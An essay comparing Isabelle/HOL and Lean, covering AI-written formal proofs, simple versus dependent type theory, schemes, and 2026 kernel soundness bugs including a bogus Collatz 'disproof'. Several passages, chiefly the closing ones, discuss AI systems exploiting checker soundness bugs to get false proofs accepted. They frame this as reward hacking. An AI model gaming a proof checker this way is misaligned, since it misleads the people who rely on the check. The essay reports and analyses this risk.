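Dmitriy Traytel, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, wanted to see how far Claude could get with little supervision. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026), a guest post on Paulson's blog, describes how Traytel chose a recent paper on financial mathematics by a second cousin, Misha Shkolnikov, and two co-authors. Claude worked through PIDE MCP, a tool by Kevin Kappelmann that gives an AI system much the same live view of Isabelle as a human user has. Traytel's instructions were roughly to formalise the paper. After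 that, Traytel often encouraged Claude to keep going and occasionally advised it to look in the AFP before defining something new. The stronger model, Claude Fable 5, wrote as much as its usage limits allowed, then left notes and plans for Claude Opus 5 to continue. The proof was finished after three weeks and is more than 100,000 lines long.

Isabelle's kernel checked every step, but the main theorem has a complicated statement, and only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the formal version means the same as the original. Traytel admits to being "quite clueless" about this area of mathematics.

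Similar projects in Lean were faster. The mathematician Scott Armstrong reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) that he and his collaborators formalised a well-known theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines, and a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours. The projects formalised different papers, and Traytel had a single subscription with tight limits, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to the proof assistant.

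### Paulson's own trials

Paulson began in July 2025 by asking the Chinese model DeepSeek to restate a theorem about n-dimensional real vectors for abstract Euclidean spaces. Isabelle accepted its second answer. Paulson remembered the same task taking him most of an hour. He did not ask for the proof, which he thought would be too hard.

When he described this on the Isabelle developers' mailing list, another subscriber objected that most language models are trained on material from anywhere, regardless of licence, and wanted the maintainers to consider Anubis, a program that deters automated scrapers. AFP entries have open-source licences, which generally allow reuse but usually require credit, and a model's output seldom credits the proofs it draws on. Paulson suspected that DeepSeek had taken material from an AFP entry on differential equations.

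By 2026 Paulson was giving Claude whole proofs, using tools that Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan had built to connect AI systems to Isabelle. In his workshop slides *AI and Isabelle*, he reports mixed results. He obtained a proof of Urysohn's metrisation theorem, a standard result in topology, simply by pasting in a textbook proof a few lines at a time. A result in Ramsey theory was much harder, and he did not attempt the part that depended on reading a diagram.

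The best documented trial was the translation of a proof of Feuerbach's theorem, which says that a certain circle through nine special points of a triangle touches the triangle's inscribed circle and three related circles. Paulson gave Claude 4.6 the HOL Light proof one lemma at a time. The original has 214 lines, and Claude's translation had nearly 1,500, even with hints. The translation was longer partly because HOL Light has tactics for arguing "without loss of generality". These automatically move one corner of the triangle to the origin and rotate one side onto the horizontal axis, and Claude had to spell out both steps. Paulson cut the translation first to 900 lines and later to under 750 (Paulson 2026, *Feuerbach's Theorem*).

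Paulson did most of this simplification by hand, which somewhat weakens his claim in *Why not just use Lean?* that Sledgehammer makes AI proofs easy to tidy. Length is a poor measure of readability, though. The HOL Light proof is short because it consists of dense tactics. Claude's proof was repetitive and used needlessly small steps, but it had a clear structure and sensible names, and it followed the usual Isabelle conventions.

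Lean proofs were easier for Claude to translate, because they have more structure. Claude ported the optional stopping theorem, a result about fair games, from Lean within hours and without help. Paulson wrote of this port, "I have no idea whether it is correct", but he argues that such translation will eventually make the choice of proof assistant unimportant.

### Does anyone need to read them?

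Paulson argues that people must inspect machine-written proofs and make them readable. Programmers have run compiled code without reading it since the 1950s, but in his words, "Proofs are not compiled code!" A compiler starts from a precise program, while mathematical texts contain gaps and errors. Formal proofs, unlike machine code, can be readable. A language model might also exploit a soundness bug in the proof assistant, and people want more from a proof than a computer check.

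In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) set out a recent combinatorics proof and show parts of the Isabelle version to illustrate how clearly a formal language can express the reasoning.

The best case against Paulson starts from the LCF approach, in which the kernel checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, noting that people with enough confidence in the checker "have been happily letting LLMs write proofs". He gives an example in HOL Light, which has survived unusually thorough audits.

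In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor distinguish between building a library for others to use and checking a single result. Their guide is for mathematicians who want to know whether their own theorems are right. These readers have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but don't need to understand the proof.

This is a good answer to much of what Paulson says about correctness. If an error in the source leads a model to write a wrong definition or theorem, people can find it by reading the definitions and the theorem. If the source has a gap in its proof, the model has to fill it before the kernel accepts the proof. Soundness bugs are a real danger, but checking the proof with a second, independent program is a more practical defence than reading it, since few readers would notice such a bug in 100,000 lines.

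Paulson's argument is stronger for proofs that people want to learn from or build on. Proofs in a shared library need repairs when definitions change, and anyone generalising a theorem has to see which assumptions each step uses. Such proofs are more like source code, which programmers do read. Stan Letovsky, whose doctoral research in the 1980s examined how programmers understand the software they maintain, makes a related comparison in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026). Responding to complaints that a recent set of OpenAI proofs gave no insight, he suggests that mathematicians could learn from research on understanding programs.

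AI systems can also do some of the tidying. Five days after the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Anthropic used Claude to produce a readable edition of 478,000 lines, less than 3% of the original length. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the Riemann zeta function, reports that over 2,000 further changes hardly shortened it, and that he still would not call it elegant.

Even a well-edited machine proof may lack the insight that mathematicians value in human proofs. Tao (2025) points out that people looking for a proof try different strategies and learn from the ones that fail. Most of the benefit goes to the researchers, but some reaches readers through the order of the argument and the choice of notation. An editor can improve both in a finished proof, but would have to work through the mathematics to know which improvements matter.

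## Is simple type theory enough? Criticisms and Paulson's replies

Isabelle/HOL is based on simple type theory, in which types cannot depend on values. Many Lean users avoid Isabelle partly because of community size, but also because they doubt that such a simple logic is enough for modern mathematics.

### Schemes as a test

By 2014, people had used HOL Light and Isabelle to formalise several famous theorems with very long proofs, including the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. Most mathematicians were unimpressed. As Paulson recalls in *Why not just use Lean?*, they pointed out that none of these proofs involved the elaborate constructions of mainstream research. Their standard example was the scheme, the basic object of algebraic geometry since Alexander Grothendieck introduced it around 1960.

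In 2017, Kevin Buzzard proposed defining schemes as a challenge for Lean. In February 2019, he asked in Lean's Zulip chat whether Isabelle could define them too: "Everyone seems to think it will be hell, apart from Larry." A year later, he asked Isabelle's users the same question on his blog. He wrote that nobody knew what Isabelle/HOL could do "before it breaks", and that mathematicians choosing a system needed to find out.

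A scheme is built from rings, which are systems of numbers or functions that one can add, subtract and multiply. Grothendieck turned each commutative ring R into a space, Spec R, whose points are the prime ideals of R. For the integers, there is a point for each prime number and one for zero. Each open region U of the space has its own ring, O(U), of functions allowed there. If U leaves out only the prime 2, O(U) consists of the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. If U also leaves out 3, the denominators may have 3 as a factor too. Such an assignment of rings to regions is a sheaf if functions that agree wherever their regions overlap always combine into exactly one function. A scheme is a space with a sheaf of rings that looks like some Spec R around every point.

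The difficulty for Isabelle is that O(U) depends on U. In Lean, a ring is normally a type with operations, so O(U) is a type that depends on a value. Buzzard concluded that "a sheaf is a dependent type", and predicted that any workaround in Isabelle would be unable to use type classes, and would therefore lose the existing library of facts about rings.

Paulson took the objection seriously. In *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson, 2025), he recalls that when the European Research Council funded his ALEXANDRIA project, he fully expected to "hit a wall". Much of Isabelle's analysis library treated a topological space as a type, and Isabelle's algebra library was old. He was especially afraid of field extensions, which add a root of a polynomial to a field. Adding i to the real numbers, for example, gives the complex numbers. But Paulo Emílio de Vilhena and Martin Baillon soon proved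 that every field has an algebraically closed extension, whose construction takes an infinite series of such steps. According to Paulson, no one had proved this in any proof assistant before. Anthony Bordg then led the work on schemes.

### Sets instead of types

Bordg's team solved the problem by representing each structure as a set with operations, and using locales to package them with their assumptions. A group can look like this:

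```
locale group =
  fixes G :: "'a set"
    and mult :: "'a ⇒ 'a ⇒ 'a" (infixl "⋅" 70)
    and e :: "'a"
  assumes closed: "x ∈ G ⟹ y ∈ G ⟹ x ⋅ y ∈ G"
    and assoc: "x ∈ G ⟹ y ∈ G ⟹ z ∈ G ⟹
                (x ⋅ y) ⋅ z = x ⋅ (y ⋅ z)"
    and unit: "e ∈ G" "x ∈ G ⟹ e ⋅ x = x"
    and inverse: "x ∈ G ⟹ ∃y ∈ G. y ⋅ x = e"
```

Here `'a` stands for any type, and G is a set of elements of that type. For a positive whole number n, the complex numbers z with zⁿ = 1 form a group of n elements under multiplication. Making this group a type would require a type that depends on n. As a set, it is the ordinary expression {z. zⁿ = 1}, in which n can be a variable, and its elements are complex numbers whatever n is. A locale is logically a predicate, so to apply its theorems here, the user proves that `group` holds of this set, multiplication and 1.

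The drawback is that every law now has conditions such as x ∈ G. The user, or more often an automatic tool, has to prove that each element belongs to the right set, which a type checker would otherwise establish from the element's type. John Harrison disliked this approach for vectors because the types don't prevent taking the dot product of vectors of different lengths. In HOL Light he instead represented the dimension n by a type with n elements, so that a vector is a function from that type to the real numbers. Paulson (2018), in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory*, points out that this trick supports a lot of analysis, but admits that things "start to get ugly" when dimensions have to be added or multiplied.

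*Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (Bordg, Paulson and Li, 2021) uses sets to define schemes. Its sheaf is a function that takes a region, which is a set of points, and returns a set of ring elements. The elements of all the rings have the same type, but each region has its own set, addition and multiplication, and the axioms apply only to open regions. The formalisation has 7,300 lines and entered the Archive of Formal Proofs in March 2021 as *Grothendieck's Schemes in Algebraic Geometry*. It proves that every affine scheme, one that looks like a single Spec R, is a scheme. Buzzard's group had proved the same theorem in Lean to check their definition.

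Schemes also exposed an oddity of simple types. The definition requires "some ring R" to exist around each point, but higher-order logic has no formula for the claim that a type with some property exists. The Isabelle definition therefore has an extra parameter only to fix the type of R's elements. In principle this loses no generality, since one can recover R from the functions on the region around the point, but a textbook reader would not expect the parameter.

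In everyday use, the method makes statements and proofs long. A ring takes five arguments (the set, addition, multiplication, zero and one), and a map between two rings takes eleven. Isabelle had no convenient way to bundle these arguments. In a 2022 talk, *How to Do Maths without Dependent Types*, Bordg reported that one proof took 14 lines in the textbook and 200 in Isabelle. The team also wrote a new topology library because the two already in Isabelle did not fit the method.

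Buzzard had asked whether Isabelle could do schemes, and Bordg and colleagues showed that it could. But they formalised only the definition and its basic theorems, and most of algebraic geometry lies beyond that. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since gone much further into the subject. The 7,300-line Isabelle development is too small to show whether the long lists of arguments would remain manageable in one the size of the Lean proof.

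### Do dependent types give nicer proofs?

Paulson says that after ALEXANDRIA, people stopped saying that mathematics needs dependent types and began saying that dependent types give "nicer proofs". He replies that "they never proved this claim" and that dependent types create their own difficulties.

His example is a type T(n) that depends on a number n, such as the type of lists of length n. In Lean, T(n+1) and T(1+n) are different types, even though n+1 = 1+n is easy to prove. Lean treats two types as the same only if it can make them identical by unfolding definitions and calculating. It defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n+1 unfolds to "the number after n", but 1+n cannot be unfolded while n is unknown. If a theorem expects a list of length n+1, a user with a list of length 1+n must insert a conversion, and later proofs may have to deal with it. In Isabelle, all lists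 of numbers have the same type and the length is a separate fact about the list, so the user can just replace 1+n with n+1.

Type theorists accepted this restriction because whether two expressions are equal is undecidable in general. If every provable equation counted, no program could reliably check types. Paulson says the consensus shifted to the narrower notion of equality around 1990.

*Schemes in Lean* (Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes two such difficulties. One involved R[1/f], the ring R extended with fractions whose denominators are powers of f. Mathematicians treat R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/fg] as equal. For the integers with f = 2 and g = 3, both consist of the fractions whose denominators have no prime factors other than 2 and 3. But Lean constructs them differently, and a step that takes one line in the Stacks Project, an online reference work, grew to several hundred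 lines of Lean.

This problem, which Bordg cites as one that Isabelle avoids, has little to do with dependent types. As Buzzard and colleagues note, the two rings are different objects in set theory as well. In their second version, they solved the problem by proving theorems about any ring that behaves like R[1/f] rather than about one particular construction, which removed hundreds of lines. Isabelle's locales have the advantage of encouraging this style from the start, but Lean users can write that way too. Bordg and colleagues also followed a different textbook, which avoids the troublesome step. The third Lean version, which went into Mathlib, follows the same textbook.

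Buzzard's other difficulty does support Paulson, because it would not have arisen in Isabelle. The group had a map ι that leaves every point where it is, so ι(U) = U for each region U. This equation is a theorem but does not hold by definition, so when they tried to replace ι(U) with U inside the type O(ι(U)), Lean reported errors. They got the replacement to work, and then the mathematician Reid Barton found a trick that made it unnecessary.

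Buzzard and colleagues answer that such trouble can be a sign of bad definitions, and that they were beginners in 2017. By 2021 the Lean community had a much better idea of how to arrange modern mathematics in dependent type theory. Buzzard's team also found parts of the work remarkably smooth, where one line of very abstract mathematics became one line of Lean. Many people have told Paulson that the secret of dependent types is "knowing when not to use them", and he takes this as a reason to do without them. To a Lean user, it is ordinary advice about a powerful tool. Neither side has compared equally experienced users formalising the same text in both systems, so the claim about nicer proofs has been neither proved nor disproved.

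Paulson also argues that simpler logics are easier to automate. In 2018 he pointed out that Isabelle's `auto` applied more than 2,800 rewriting rules at once, while Rocq's rewriting commands applied one named rule at a time. The gap has narrowed. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 describe improvements to `grind`, its newer automatic tool, and an option that makes Lean suggest a proof wherever one is missing.

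Paulson admits that in 2017 he would have been much more cautious about what Isabelle could handle. He also concedes that Lean "gets a lot of things right", and he envies its huge community and Blueprint, a tool that links a written outline of a proof to the formal statements and shows which parts are finished. The community's most important product is probably Lean's library, Mathlib. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems, with more than 700 contributors. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture and later chose Lean for a planned library of modern mathematical definitions.

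### Is higher-order logic too weak?

After Paulson's post of November 2025, a reader objected on the forum Hacker News that higher-order logic is too weak for mathematics developed since the Second World War. This objection is about whether the axioms are strong enough to prove theorems about a concept, which is a separate question from whether the logic can express the concept conveniently.

Paulson agrees that higher-order logic is "much, much weaker" than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). In higher-order logic, one can start with the natural numbers, form the type of sets of numbers, then the type of sets of sets of numbers, and so on for any finite number of steps. But one cannot put all these levels into a single set, because the elements of a set must have the same type. In ZF, one can do this and then keep building larger sets. ZF can therefore prove that higher-order logic is consistent,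 which higher-order logic cannot prove about itself. Lean's logic is at least as strong as set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ZF with the axiom of choice into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate back using additional axioms about very large sets.

Paulson replies that most mathematics needs only the lower levels of the type hierarchy. Schemes are a good example, because their definitions are intricate but need only a few levels. If the elements of R have type `'a`, a point of Spec R is a set of those elements, a region is a set of points, and the collection of all regions is one level above that.

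Paulson remembers just "a couple of proofs" in ALEXANDRIA that needed the axioms of ZF, for theorems that mention objects of set theory in their statements. In such cases Isabelle's users can declare a type of ZF sets and add the axioms for it. They then have to trust those axioms, but mathematicians generally do anyway. Questions in ordinary analysis can also lead into set theory. Wetzel's problem, for example, asks whether a family of analytic functions must be countable if it takes only countably many values at each point. The answer depends on the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Paulson formalised this result in Isabelle/HOL, as Koutsoukou-Argyraki notes in *What can formal systems do for mathematics?*

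This reply is convincing about strength, but the objection about generality is harder to answer. Category theorists speak of the category of all sets or all rings, but in Isabelle/HOL "all rings" ordinarily means all rings with elements of one given type. Paulson acknowledged in 2018 that a mathematician can "burst free of any formalism" simply by mentioning the category of all sets. He made "no claim" that higher-order logic was the best foundation, and hoped people would be able to move proofs between systems.

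### Stored proofs and the Collatz "disproof"

Lean's users also raise an objection about trust. Lean can export its proof objects to a file for outside checkers, while Isabelle normally keeps only the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, explains that an outside checker can be written in a different language and share no code with Lean. Someone who runs several checkers only has to trust that they don't all have the same weakness. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) lists three such checkers and argues that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single one would catch.

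Paulson considers stored proofs useless. He complained in *Why not just use Lean?* that it is "nuts" to waste "tens of megabytes" on them when memory is expensive, but gave no source for the figure. A commenter on Hacker News replied that Lean's kernel checks the proof of a theorem once and never uses it again, and that most of Lean's heavy memory use comes from other parts of the system. Another said that Isabelle also uses a lot of memory. Nobody in the discussion offered measurements. Lean must keep the proofs somewhere, since it can export them later. But tens of megabytes are well under one per cent of an ordinary laptop's memory, so the saving from discarding proofs hardly matters now, although it was vital on the Stanford computer where Milner began.

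The argument about trust became concrete on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel and Nanoda, the main outside checker, both accepted the proof, but it was bogus. Claude and people who read the proof could tell that it was cheating. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a version of HOL Light with a formally verified implementation, and according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* he used the stunt to launch a company.

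Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, recounts the bug's history in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan isolated the bug on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The kernel's code for nested inductive types lacked a check. These are data types defined in terms of themselves through another type. An example is a tree in which each node has a list of smaller trees.

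Paulson responded two days later in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it doesn't start either. He said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He also blamed the size of Lean's kernel. Isabelle's developers construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but a mistake in that code cannot make a false statement provable.

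Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 give a different account of Nanoda's failure. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have the bug in Lean's kernel. It accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. It took two separate bugs for both programs to accept it, which is how independent checking should work.

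Paulson's claim that outside checkers had never caught anything was soon out of date. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe another kernel bug. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported it, using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent used the bug to build two false proofs, and the outside checker Nanoda rejected both. The notes also describe a bug that let a false proof past both the kernel and Nanoda, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. Outside checkers therefore stop some false proofs, but they share some of the kernel's weaknesses. So far, however, people and AI models have found these bugs by looking for them rather than by noticing that two checkers disagreed.

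Paulson's criticism of the kernel's size has better support. The release of 10 August fixed five definite soundness bugs, including the Collatz one, and several of the fixes concern inductive types. These bugs are a reason to keep the kernel small, but they are not a reason to avoid storing proofs. Isabelle's optional proof objects show that a system can do both, and an outside checker would be easier to write for a small kernel.

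Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, which Paulson discussed on his blog in January 2026. The best known involve circular definitions, found by Steven Obua and later by Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu. That same month, Makarius (2026) announced a separate problem in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*. The December release had to be replaced because its command for checking whole projects accepted `sorry` in place of a proof. The kernel was sound, but the command could report success for an unfinished project. Paulson says that Isabelle has had few soundness bugs, though more than HOL Light or HOL4, and he recommends those two, or Candle, to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

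But counting bugs is a poor way to rank the systems. One commenter on Hacker News found soundness bugs in major checkers for Metamath, a system with an extremely simple logic, and explained that few people had studied their code. Lean has many more users, and AI companies are now searching its kernel for mistakes. An equally determined search of Isabelle might also find more bugs.

For most of Paulson's career, such bugs were more embarrassing than harmful. In a mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz and others, he said that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. He was talking about people who wanted their proofs to be right. An AI system that is rewarded for any proof the kernel accepts gets the same reward for a false proof that exploits a bug, and it can search for bugs for much longer than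 a person would. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* offers a wager that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers.
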